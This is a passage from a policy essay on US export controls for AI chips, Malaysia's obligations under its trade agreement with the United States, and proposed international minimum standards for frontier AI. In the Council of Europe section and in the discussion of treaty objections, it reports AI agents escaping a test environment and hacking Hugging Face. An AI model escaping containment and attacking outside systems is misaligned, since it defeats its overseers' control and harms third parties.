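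A year later, the United States extended the requirement to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that issues export licences, dates this to 17 November 2023 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). A Chinese company therefore couldn't avoid the requirement by buying chips through a subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur.

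It could apparently still rent them. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had earlier advised that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. As demand for chips fell in China, it rose in nearby countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly appeared among the top ten importers of AI chips.

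The Biden administration tried to deal with this in January 2025 through the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for chip exports to most of the world and limited how many chips countries such as Malaysia could buy. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule. American demands have therefore loosened as well as tightened, unlike the limits in the Montreal Protocol.

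### Articles 5.1 and 5.2 of the trade agreement

The Trump administration sought Malaysia's cooperation on export controls through trade talks. In April 2025 the president announced a 24 percent "reciprocal" tariff on Malaysian goods. The two governments then negotiated the *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) and signed it on 26 October. It left a 19 percent tariff on most Malaysian goods and exempted some.

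Under Article 5.1, if the United States restricts imports from a third country and considers the restriction relevant to its own economic or national security, it intends to notify Malaysia. Malaysia must then adopt or maintain "a measure with equivalent restrictive effect", or agree on a timeline with the United States. For example, if the United States restricted Chinese steel on security grounds, Malaysia could have to restrict it too.

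Article 5.2, on exports, matters more for chips. Malaysia must "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States". It must also ensure that its companies don't "backfill" these controls by selling customers what American companies may no longer sell them. The United States adopts unilateral controls without anyone else's agreement, so these obligations go far beyond Resolution 1540.

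The words "in force" could mean the controls that existed when the agreement was signed or whatever controls exist at any given time. On the second reading, each new American control would become a Malaysian duty without another negotiation. That would be a faster ratchet than the one Drahos describes in intellectual property, where the stronger party has to negotiate the next agreement.

The agreement promises Malaysia little in return on chips. If the United States decides that Malaysia is cooperating, it "may" take this into account when administering its export controls. Article 7.4 also leaves the United States free to impose more tariffs for its economic or national security.

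Malaysian critics said that Article 5.1 would force the country to follow American sanctions and give up its neutrality between the United States and China. They also saw Article 5.2 as a loss of sovereignty. Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) replied in *Frequently Asked Questions About the Malaysia–USA's Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) that Malaysia would discuss each issue with the United States first, and would need to act only on shared concerns and under its own laws.

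Article 5.1 gives the ministry's reading some support. It refers to "a shared economic or national security concern", and a timeline needs Malaysia's consent. But the article doesn't specify who decides whether a concern is shared, and it contains no express right to refuse.

The reply on Article 5.2 is weaker. The ministry said the article "merely" provides for cooperation on sensitive goods, and pointed out that Malaysia already had the Strategic Trade Act. It didn't address the duty to align with all unilateral American controls. The article says Malaysia will act "through its domestic regulatory process", which describes how Malaysia must carry out the duty but doesn't clearly make it optional.

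The ministry's better argument was that Malaysia would be worse off without the agreement. The United States was Malaysia's largest export market in 2024, buying goods worth RM198.65 billion. Without the agreement, the ministry expected US tariffs of 24 percent or higher and feared new tariffs on semiconductors. As in the earlier example of a threat to existing access, Malaysia could be right to sign even if the agreement left it worse off than before the threat.

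### Whether the agreement binds Malaysia

In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency powers law behind the reciprocal tariffs doesn't authorise tariffs. The ruling removed much of the tariff threat that Malaysia had made concessions to avoid. For example, Article 5.3 of the agreement lets the United States respond to certain Malaysian trade deals by restoring the tariff from the president's April 2025 order, which the court had just found unlawful. In March Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, called the agreement "null and void".

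The court ruled on a question of American law, however, and such a ruling doesn't cancel an international agreement. The agreement had not yet taken effect anyway. Under Article 7.2, it enters into force 60 days after the two governments notify each other that they have completed their legal procedures, unless they choose another date. Later reports described it as unratified and still under assessment.

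According to those reports, Malaysia has signed Articles 5.1 and 5.2 but isn't bound by them. Even so, under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must not defeat its purpose until the state makes clear that it won't join. A government that is still assessing an agreement hasn't quite rejected it, even if "null and void" sounds clear.

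Malaysia has a practical reason to leave the matter open. A formal rejection might gain it little and bring new tariffs, because the US president can still impose them under other laws, including one on imports that affect national security.

### The chip rule of November 2026

The United States soon obtained much of what Article 5.2 would have given it on chips, without needing Malaysia's signature. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, so it applied at once, and BIS may change it after reading public comments, which are due by 19 January 2027.

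The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion unusually high. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Chips for companies that have their headquarters or a parent company in the United States don't need this licence if the seller reports the transaction.

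A separate part of the rule applies to data centres everywhere. Suppliers need a licence to provide chips to a data centre if they know it will supply a large amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The exemption for American companies doesn't apply to this part.

The limit is 12 million units of *total processing performance*. A chip's score is roughly the number of trillions of operations it can do per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 can do nearly 2,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its score is nearly 16,000. A data centre would reach the limit by renting out about 750 H100s, a figure that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) attributes to TechCrunch. The largest AI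 data centres have hundreds of thousands of chips. Operators can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work between sites, because linked data centres count as one.

The following invented cases show how the two licence requirements fit together.

| Operator and customer | Licence because of the country? | Licence because of the customer? |
|---|---|---|
| American company in Malaysia, 2,000 H100s for an American bank | No, but the seller must report it | No |
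| American company in Malaysia, 2,000 H100s for a Chinese AI company | No, but the seller must report it | Yes |
| Malaysian company in Malaysia, 2,000 H100s for Malaysian hospitals | Yes | No |
| Malaysian company in Malaysia, 500 H100s for a Chinese AI company | Yes | No, below the limit |
| Japanese company in Japan, 2,000 H100s for a Chinese AI company | No | Yes |

The rule also covers chips already installed. A data centre that lawfully bought chips for another purpose needs American permission if it starts renting too much capacity to Chinese companies. Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that an app shows its users, don't require a licence.

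A data centre that was already above the limit before publication has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If it continues without one, it will "face future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS may struggle to fine a company with no assets in the United States, but it can cut off the company's supply of chips.

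BIS also says that its 2023 rule already covered much of this business, so some data centres may have been breaking American law for three years. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about these earlier arrangements contestable. WilmerHale adds that BIS had supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation. An American court might eventually find that BIS has exceeded its powers, but a Malaysian company that ignored the rule could lose access to chips long before then.

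The rule puts pressure on governments as well as companies. BIS will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and the possible consequences it lists include import restrictions and tougher chip licensing. A country can therefore face these penalties for failing to police American rules it never agreed to enforce.

### The American security argument

BIS (2026) argues that the rule brings remote access into line with the existing controls on shipments. This is a strong argument if the controls are justified at all. A Chinese company can train the same model on chips it rents in Malaysia as on chips it owns in Shenzhen. Even perfect customs inspections would not prevent this, because the rented chips never have to enter China.

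John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, argues more broadly in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the rule will protect America's lead in AI and keep its most advanced chips from its "foremost enemy". The United States has no general duty to sell Chinese companies the means to build military systems, and it can hardly rely on sellers to police themselves when the sales are so profitable.

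There are also signs of smuggling, which is a different problem from renting. American and Singaporean authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed International, a company based in Singapore, diverted Nvidia chips to China. On 24 November the United States put Megaspeed and six related companies on its Entity List, which restricts exports to those named. A company can be listed because of a significant risk of diversion, without proof that it smuggled anything.

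But the United States has not applied the security argument consistently. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced the presumption of refusing licences for certain chip sales to China with case-by-case review. A Malaysian company needs permission to buy chips for a Malaysian hospital, even though a Chinese company may now get permission to buy some advanced chips. American officials can reply that both kinds of sale need a licence and that they can refuse the more dangerous ones.

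The exemption for American companies has a security reason too. BIS can demand records from a parent company in the United States and prosecute it far more easily than it can a company in Kuala Lumpur. But the exemption gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage, because they can promise customers new chips without waiting for a licence and their Malaysian competitors can't.

Malaysia could argue at the WTO that the country licences discriminate against it. The United States would invoke Article XXI of the GATT, which lets members take certain actions they consider necessary for their essential security. If it lost, it could appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has had no judges since 2020, so the dispute would stall.

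### The work that falls on Malaysia

Malaysia had begun adding its own controls before the November rule, and the rule has increased the work. Its main tasks are these.

1. Permits. Malaysia requires a permit to export AI chips of American origin or to ship them through the country. MITI announced this on 14 July 2025, with immediate effect. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) gives July 2026, which is almost certainly a mistake. Officials have to process applications, and customs has to find chips that exporters haven't declared.
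2. Chip disclosure. Johari said on 12 November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose how much electricity they use and how many AI chips they import. He later explained that the duty covers only chips subject to American export controls. If the United States changes its list, the scope of the Malaysian duty will change with it.
3. Customer checks. Chip sellers need records showing who owns a data centre's customers, including indirect owners, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A data centre that can't supply this information may not get the chips. MITI is also collecting information about customers, and has had operators told not to host or serve the seven Megaspeed companies.
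4. Investigations. The United States listed three of the seven companies under Malaysia, although Malaysia says that only two are Malaysian. Several agencies are checking one of them, Speedmatrix, and the police have opened an investigation.
5. A new law. The government expects to introduce a data centre bill in 2027, which means drafting it, passing it and training people to apply it.

The customer checks may be the hardest. Many operators provide a building, power and cooling for servers that belong to someone else, and may not know who ultimately uses them. The Straits Times quotes Royce Tan of MBSB Research as saying that most operators also have confidentiality agreements with their clients. In late November the ministry still had no details from operators about their customers in China and was waiting for Washington to explain parts of the rule.

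Malaysia's treasury pays for the permit officers, customs inspections and police work. Data centres pay for the customer checks and for lawyers who understand American export law, and will pass on as much of the cost as they can. The United States pays its own licensing officials, but the rule provides no money for Malaysian enforcement. An international budget pays for most of the detection work in countries inspected by the IAEA, and the Montreal Protocol's fund has at least paid for customs training.

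Some of the work would be useful to Malaysia anyway. A government that approves billions of ringgit of data centres each year probably should know who uses them and how much electricity they need. Smuggling also damages Malaysia's reputation with honest investors. Still, the order in which Malaysia introduced these measures suggests that American pressure largely determined their timing.

Malaysia's trade minister advised operators on 18 November that those unwilling to comply with American rules "should not operate in Malaysia", according to The Straits Times' *Sudden chill amid a boom* (2026). Malaysia may not have ratified Article 5.2, but its minister was already making compliance with American controls on AI chips a condition of doing business there.

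### What the rule could cost the economy

Data centres and cloud computing accounted for RM123.5 billion, or 35.2 percent, of the investments Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. CIMB, a large Malaysian bank, estimated on 19 November that Malaysia had more to lose from the new rule than any other country in South-east Asia.

In the worst case, Malaysia's economic growth in 2027 would be 0.19 percentage points lower, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* (2026). The estimate assumes that data centre operations are disrupted for six months and that a quarter of the capacity under construction is postponed. Growth of 5 percent, for example, would fall to 4.81 percent. Malaysia produces roughly RM2 trillion of goods and services a year, so the loss would be around RM4 billion.

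This seems small for an industry that attracts a third of new investment. One reason is that developers spend the approved sums over several years. Another is that much of the money buys imported chips and servers, which add nothing to Malaysian output until somebody uses them. The loss would also fall mostly on developers, builders and lenders, many of them in the southern state of Johor, which has about 60 percent of the country's data centres.

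CIMB's assumptions are severe, but the outcome could be worse. Some data centres could lose Chinese customers permanently, and the estimate came out five days before the United States listed the Megaspeed companies. The estimate also measures lost growth, so the treasury can't use it to predict the cost of enforcement.

Any estimate depends on how many chips serve Chinese companies, and the figures are hard to reconcile. Several industry and government sources told The Straits Times that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, leases about 90 percent of Johor's computing capacity. Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, says Western companies generally dominate the country's largest cloud operations. A source familiar with DayOne, a big data centre company, says TikTok takes less than 40 percent of DayOne's booked capacity and uses it for ordinary processors rather than AI.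 The exemption for recommender systems could also spare part of ByteDance's business.

Lenders have become cautious. A banker in Kuala Lumpur told The Straits Times that his institution had put new deals on hold and expected the situation to become clearer in three to six months. Banks can be just as wary of customers in a grey-listed country. DayOne has postponed its stock market listing, though the delay may have other causes.

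Developers may also have to pay for electricity they no longer need. Johari told Parliament in October that data centres would have to pay for the power they had contracted even if they didn't use it. A former manager of a Malaysian data centre project said some operators had reserved half of their contracted power for Chinese clients. If those clients leave, the operators will still have to pay for that power.

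### The Pax Silica declaration

Other countries have agreed to help the United States enforce controls of this kind. On 15 November 2026, the day BIS announced the chip rule, the State Department said that the United States and nine partners had signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. The partners, which do not include Malaysia, are Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. All of them belong to Pax Silica, an American-led group that began in December 2025.

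According to VOA (2026), the declaration commits the signatories to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology that could pose significant national security risks. It also covers ports, energy and computer networks. Its duties apply to the United States as well as to its partners, but VOA doesn't mention a common budget, so each partner presumably pays its own customs officers and police. Malaysia has to help enforce rules that the United States wrote alone.

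Several partners also have more reason to agree than Malaysia does. Japan and South Korea produce chips or the equipment and materials needed to make them, and their companies could lose sales if a competitor stole their technology. Malaysia earns much of its money in this field from assembling and testing chips and from hosting data centres, so it gains less from keeping Chinese customers out.

Signing the declaration doesn't exempt a country from American licences. Singapore signed and is still one of the five countries that need them. The United Arab Emirates also signed, and faces a separate licence requirement with an exception for preapproved companies, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The same rule immediately disrupts Israeli chip designers unless they already have approval. American officials may be more receptive to the partners' requests, but the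 United States keeps the power to decide who gets the chips.

Ong Kian Ming, a former deputy trade minister of Malaysia, wants South-east Asian countries to approach Washington with a coordinated response. Four of the five countries on the list belong to ASEAN, the regional association, so a joint approach would be natural. But they compete for the same data centres, and any of them could gain by getting easier licences than its neighbours. Singapore has the least reason to wait for the others because it already has a place in Pax Silica.

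## Minimum standards proposed for frontier AI

No treaty yet sets a minimum standard for how companies test frontier AI models before release. The American chip rules control who may use advanced hardware, but they don't cover testing. Governments have produced one general convention on AI and two non-binding declarations, and the United States and China have begun to talk. Researchers' proposals go much further, and some borrow from nuclear inspection.

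### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the European Union. In September 2024 it opened for signature its *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law*. Several countries outside Europe helped write the text and can join. The United States, Britain, Israel and the European Union signed on the first day. Canada and Japan followed in early 2025, but China has not signed.

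The convention covers AI systems that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, from design to retirement. Each party must make sure that the risks of these systems are assessed and documented, and that people can complain if the systems seriously affect their rights. Each party must also consider whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or ban, though it can decide that none do.

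These duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies working for them. For other companies, a party must deal with the risks but may either apply the convention's duties or take "other appropriate measures". This choice matters a great deal for frontier AI because private companies build most of it.

The convention doesn't cover national defence, and parties needn't apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with rights. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, OpenAI said in July 2026 that its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, an online store of AI software. A government could argue that the convention covers such testing, but it would still have to explain which human right the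 break-in threatened.

Article 22 makes the convention a minimum standard by providing that nothing in it limits a party's freedom to grant "a wider measure of protection". Article 1.1 of TRIPS also allows wider protection, but only if it does not contravene the agreement, a condition Article 22 does not include. The convention's minimum is so general, though, that two parties with very different laws could both comply, and a party's protection would have to be quite poor before anyone could show a breach.

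The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. A year after the signing ceremony, no government had ratified it. Changing the text is harder, because an amendment takes effect only when every party has accepted it.

A party that falls short faces questions from the other parties at a regular conference, but no court or trade penalty. Article 26 does require each party to have independent oversight bodies with the powers, expertise and resources they need, but it leaves each party to pay for them. TRIPS expressly lets governments decide how much to spend on enforcement, so the AI agreement is stricter on this point, even though it looks weaker overall.

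### The declarations of September and November 2026

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on 21 September 2026, during the United Nations General Assembly. According to The Straits Times, the first signatories were the European Union and 20 countries, including Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. According to Hindustan Times (2026), 22 leaders signed, but none from the United States, China, Britain or France.

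The signatories want AI companies to adopt safety protocols, test every model before deployment, and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. Their declaration describes the testing as mandatory, but each government would have to pass a law to make it so. Most of the companies are based in the two countries that matter most, neither of which signed.

Under the declaration, governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. The declaration also calls on UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that would set standards, make verification possible, and bring governments together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. It doesn't specify the thresholds or call for a slowdown when systems cross them.

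The leaders want all this "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". They say that countries in every region should have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluations. This may be the most valuable part of the text for Kenya, since testing a frontier model takes specialists and computing power that few governments have. The declaration creates no agency that could provide the expertise or evaluations, and countries would have to negotiate any fund later.

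In November, France led the second initiative, the Paris call for AI safety and security, which was open to companies as well as governments. BetaKit names six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and says ten AI companies joined them, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere. Global News also lists Japan and Microsoft. Five of BetaKit's six countries had signed the September declaration, so France was the main addition.

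The companies promised to allow some independent testing, to warn others early about serious incidents, and to shut down systems that go wrong. The signatories will also work on a public collection of risk assessments in a standard format, which would let outsiders compare companies' models. Governments are supposed to develop laws that give companies "certainty" and protect citizens if AI causes large-scale damage.

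The Paris call comes closer to a minimum standard than the September one because the organisations that would have to do the testing have agreed to it. Two of them are leading American developers, although the US government didn't join. But each company still decides for itself when a system has gone wrong badly enough to shut down. Google, Meta and the Chinese government haven't signed, so a company that keeps its promise may fall behind competitors that didn't make one.

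Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the contents, but that such a statement "will never work" without regulators to follow it up. That is probably too strong for incident reporting, since companies have some reason of their own to learn how a rival's agents escaped, but it seems right for expensive duties such as delaying a profitable release.

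### The United States and China, September to November 2026

The United States and China, which stayed out of both declarations, have been talking to each other. On 24 September, President Trump received President Xi Jinping at the White House and wrote on social media that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Xi asked in his own remarks for AI to remain "under human control", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026).

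Trump and Xi did agree to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI) and a channel for telling each other about incidents, the White House announced. The next exchange was to take place by November, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would call for using the channel.

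In CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, Trump says the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes" and leads China in AI by at least a year. A leader with that view has little reason to accept a common limit, because it would hurt his country more than the one behind.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more forthcoming on 10 November, when he said he expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing methods would be useful, but it would not commit anyone to using them.

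Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) quotes Trump telling the other leaders there that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation". The same day, he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted AI rules for safety and would work together on reasonable ones (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Trump says he and Xi want moderate AI rules*). Back in Washington the next day, he said they would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He gave no details, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

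The phrase "minimum guardrails" has also circulated online, but it is unconfirmed. The phrase on record is "joint guardrails", which need not mean a minimum standard. It could mean anything from identical laws to a shared hotline.

Trump's statements may not conflict, because he seems to reject rules written by an international body but accept rules he negotiates with Xi. Rules set that way could be worse for other countries, such as Malaysia and Kenya, which could at least take part in a UN negotiation.

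Bessent reported a more specific result on 20 November, saying the presidents had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The second wording is narrower because it covers only major actions, so a drone that picks its own target in a small raid would break the first rule but perhaps not the second.

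VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that none of the written statements from the talks contains the understanding. China's foreign ministry said only that the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, raises the question of whether it is enough for a commander to approve a whole operation or whether the commander must confirm each strike. It also notes that President Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 to keep decisions about using nuclear weapons in human hands. Bessent's version is broader, but his account is the only public source for it.

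As of early December 2026, the United States and China have a channel, a dialogue and a spoken understanding, but they have published no duty that either could be shown to have broken. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026).

### Certifying countries instead of companies

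*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions rather than license companies or approve individual models. It would check whether a government properly supervises its AI companies, much as FATF evaluates how a government supervises its banks.

1. Governments create the organisation and agree on minimum standards for overseeing civilian AI. Military AI stays outside, which makes it easier for the great powers to join.
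2. Each government turns the standards into its own law. It might require a licence to train powerful models, for example, and make developers liable for damage.
3. The organisation examines the country's laws and how well its regulator applies them.
4. If the country passes, the organisation certifies it. A company there then deals only with its national regulator.
5. Certified countries ban imports from uncertified ones if AI from an uncertified country went into making the goods.
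6. They can also refuse to export the inputs for AI, above all advanced chips, to uncertified countries.
7. The organisation can make steps 5 and 6 conditions of certification. A country that keeps trading with outsiders then risks losing its own certificate.

Aviation already has a similar system. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets safety standards and audits how governments apply them. The United States also makes its own assessments. In May 2021 it decided that Mexico's aviation authority fell short, and Mexican airlines could not add new routes to the United States until September 2023. The airlines might have been safe, but they lost business because their government had failed, which gave them a strong reason to press it to improve.

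The import ban is harder to apply to AI than to airlines. An aircraft has a nationality and lands at an airport. Suppose an uncertified country exports cars, and a locally trained model designed the brakes and runs the factory. The cars would look like any others, so customs officers would need records from every supplier. As more firms use AI, the ban could reach almost everything the country sells. The export ban on chips is easier to apply because few companies make them.

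The threat of an import ban also depends on how many markets take part. For example, a country might earn 40 a year from exports made with AI, divided equally among 20 markets, so that each is worth 2. Meeting the standards would cost it 10 a year. If five markets enforce the ban, the country loses 10 whether it complies or stays out. If six do, it loses 12 by staying out, so it does better to seek certification. A single market would be enough if it were worth 12. The organisation would therefore need either many members or a few very large ones, and its first members would bear the cost of a ban that had little effect.

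Certification also has a political weakness, because an organisation that depends on the American market would find it hard to refuse the United States a certificate. If it made an exception, other countries could fairly say that the minimum applied only to them.

### Three other designs

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten, 2025) reviews earlier proposals and combines some of them into a "conditional AI safety treaty". The treaty would set a threshold for the computing power used to train a model. Developers of models above the threshold would have to undergo audits of the model, their information security and their corporate governance. A network of national AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could order a pause if it found the risks unacceptable.

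The condition makes the proposal attractive because governments that disagree about whether AI is dangerous could still sign. A government that expects no unacceptable risk also expects no pause. But when the institutes want to order a pause, some company will be about to finish its best model, and its government will have strong reason to dispute the finding of unacceptable risk. Requests for special nuclear inspections cause the same problem.

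The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group, expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone if companies build it with present methods, and wants governments to halt development before then. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) contains MIRI's draft treaty, under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs and bans research leading towards superintelligence.

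The draft measures training in floating-point operations, the basic calculations that chips perform. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and put those between 10²² and 10²⁴ under supervision. Outside estimates put the original GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twenty times the limit. The ban would therefore prevent anyone from repeating GPT-4's training run, as well as stopping the next generation of models, but people could still use existing models.

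Countries would also have to register and monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s. This is much stricter than the American rule of November 2026, whose limit corresponds to about 750 H100s. The size limit is this low so that a secret group of chips below it could break the training limit of 10²⁴ operations only very slowly. In practice an H100 might manage 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in training, so 16 of them would do 6.4 × 10¹⁵ and need about 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or five years, to reach 10²⁴. They would reach the lower figure of 10²² in 18 days, so small unsupervised runs would remain possible.

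MIRI's draft proposes the toughest measures against countries that don't join. Coalition members would keep chips from them and could respond to dangerous AI work with sanctions, then sabotage, and as a last resort military force. Using or threatening force raises both legal and moral problems. The UN Charter allows force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. If a country joined because of an unlawful threat of force, Article 52 of the Vienna Convention would make its consent void.

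Haydn Belfield's proposal in *Four institutions for governing and developing frontier AI* (2025) is closer to existing institutions. Countries would first regulate large training runs at home, requiring risk assessments and approval in advance. An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would then harmonise and monitor these national systems. The Secure Chips Agreement, the counterpart of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would bar countries without a certified system from importing advanced chips.

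This is certification with a narrower and probably more practical penalty. Customs officers would have to find chips, which few companies make, instead of tracing AI through every car's supply chain. The penalty would be a serious threat to a country that hopes to build data centres, but a much weaker one to a country that makes its own chips, as China increasingly does.

Belfield's fourth institution would be a joint project in which the United States and its allies carry out the largest training runs. He thinks this would be safer and more legitimate than leaving the work to a few companies. Countries outside the project would accept inspection and a limit on their imports while the states that designed the rules went on building the most powerful systems, an arrangement similar to the one behind Brazil's complaint about nuclear weapons.

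| | Minimum duty | Trigger | Who could change it | Penalty for outsiders | Where enforcement costs arise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | Supervise civilian AI to an agreed standard | Failing the organisation's review | The new organisation | Loss of trade in AI-dependent goods and in chips | National regulators; customs, for tracing supply chains |
| Scholefield, Martin and Barten | Audit large training runs; pause if told to | A computing threshold, then a finding of unacceptable risk | Treaty members, as research develops | No automatic trade ban | Safety institutes; developers under audit |
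| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | No very large training runs or research towards superintelligence | 10²⁴ operations, with supervision from 10²² | A technical body under the member governments | No chips, then sanctions and possibly force | Chip registers, inspectors and intelligence services |
| Belfield | A certified system for regulating frontier AI | A computing threshold in national law | The new agency, with its members | No imports of advanced chips | National regulators, the agency and export controls |

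The last column follows from what each design would require people to do. All four cover duties and verification in far more detail than budgets. They also treat countries that can't supervise AI properly as unwilling to do so. Under a trade ban, a government that lacks the engineers would lose its access just like one that refuses to hire them.

### The objection that a treaty would be premature or harmful

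Many people who take AI risks seriously still oppose treaties like these, partly because nobody knows yet what they should require. Governments could count CFC factories and weigh plutonium, but experts don't agree on which abilities make a model dangerous or how to test for them. A bad standard could last for decades if amending it requires every party's consent.

A fixed limit on computing power becomes less strict as training methods improve. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved roughly every eight months. At that rate, it falls to an eighth in two years, so a limit of 10²⁴ operations would then permit a model that would have taken 8 × 10²⁴ when the treaty was signed. The estimate is uncertain, with a plausible range of about five to 14 months, but even the slowest rate in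 that range would undermine a fixed limit within a few years. MIRI proposes letting a technical body lower the limit and banning some of the research that improves the methods. Enforcing the ban would mean inspecting scientists' research, which is much more intrusive than counting chips.

Others argue that a treaty could make matters worse. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), Nora Belrose warns that safety researchers need capable models to experiment on, and that a pause would favour countries that ignored it. Belrose adds that hardware would keep improving during the pause, so progress could be dangerously sudden when it ended. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to restricting powerful AI to a few approved developers, which they think concentrates power and leaves society dependent on those few. They would rather spend the effort on making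 hospitals, banks and networks harder to attack. WGCU reports that Trump has long maintained that regulation would hold back American companies and help China.

Supporters can reply that waiting is also risky. The Hugging Face attack came out of a test by one of the best-resourced companies in the world, and negotiating a treaty takes years even when governments want one. The Montreal Protocol began with modest cuts that its parties later tightened. The conditional treaty takes the same approach to AI, settling the procedure first and leaving the hardest decision until there is evidence to support it.

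This reply works well for modest duties. Governments don't need to agree on when AI becomes dangerous to report incidents, let outsiders test models, or publish risk assessments in one format. Several companies have already promised in Paris to do these things, so a treaty would mainly extend the duties to their competitors. The reply is weaker for MIRI's ban, because the whole case for the ban depends on how likely catastrophe is. Someone who puts the chance at 50 percent may accept chip inspections everywhere and even the threat of force, but those measures will seem the greater danger to anyone who puts it at one in ten thousand.

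Belrose's argument about countries that ignore a pause is also much weaker if China and the United States both take part, since no other country is close to them in frontier AI. The argument applies fully if only one of them pauses. Scher and colleagues accept this and concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

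## How stronger states could raise a frontier AI minimum, and who would pay

The United States and China, the two leading AI states, share no binding minimum standard for frontier AI, and none seems close. Before the November summit, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Any account of how stronger states would raise such a minimum is therefore an inference from the rules they already apply and researchers' proposals.

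Suppose governments agreed on a modest minimum that required companies to report training runs above a computing threshold, test their models for dangerous capabilities such as help with cyberattacks, and report serious incidents. Some governments already want something like this. In September 2026, Tan Kiat How, a Singaporean minister, called for common ground on evaluation, safeguards and incident reporting without making "every country regulate AI in the same way", according to The Straits Times' *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (2026).

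A stronger party that wanted a higher minimum could set conditions on access to chips or to its own market, add a clause to a trade agreement, or publish a list of countries that fall short.

### Conditions on chip supply

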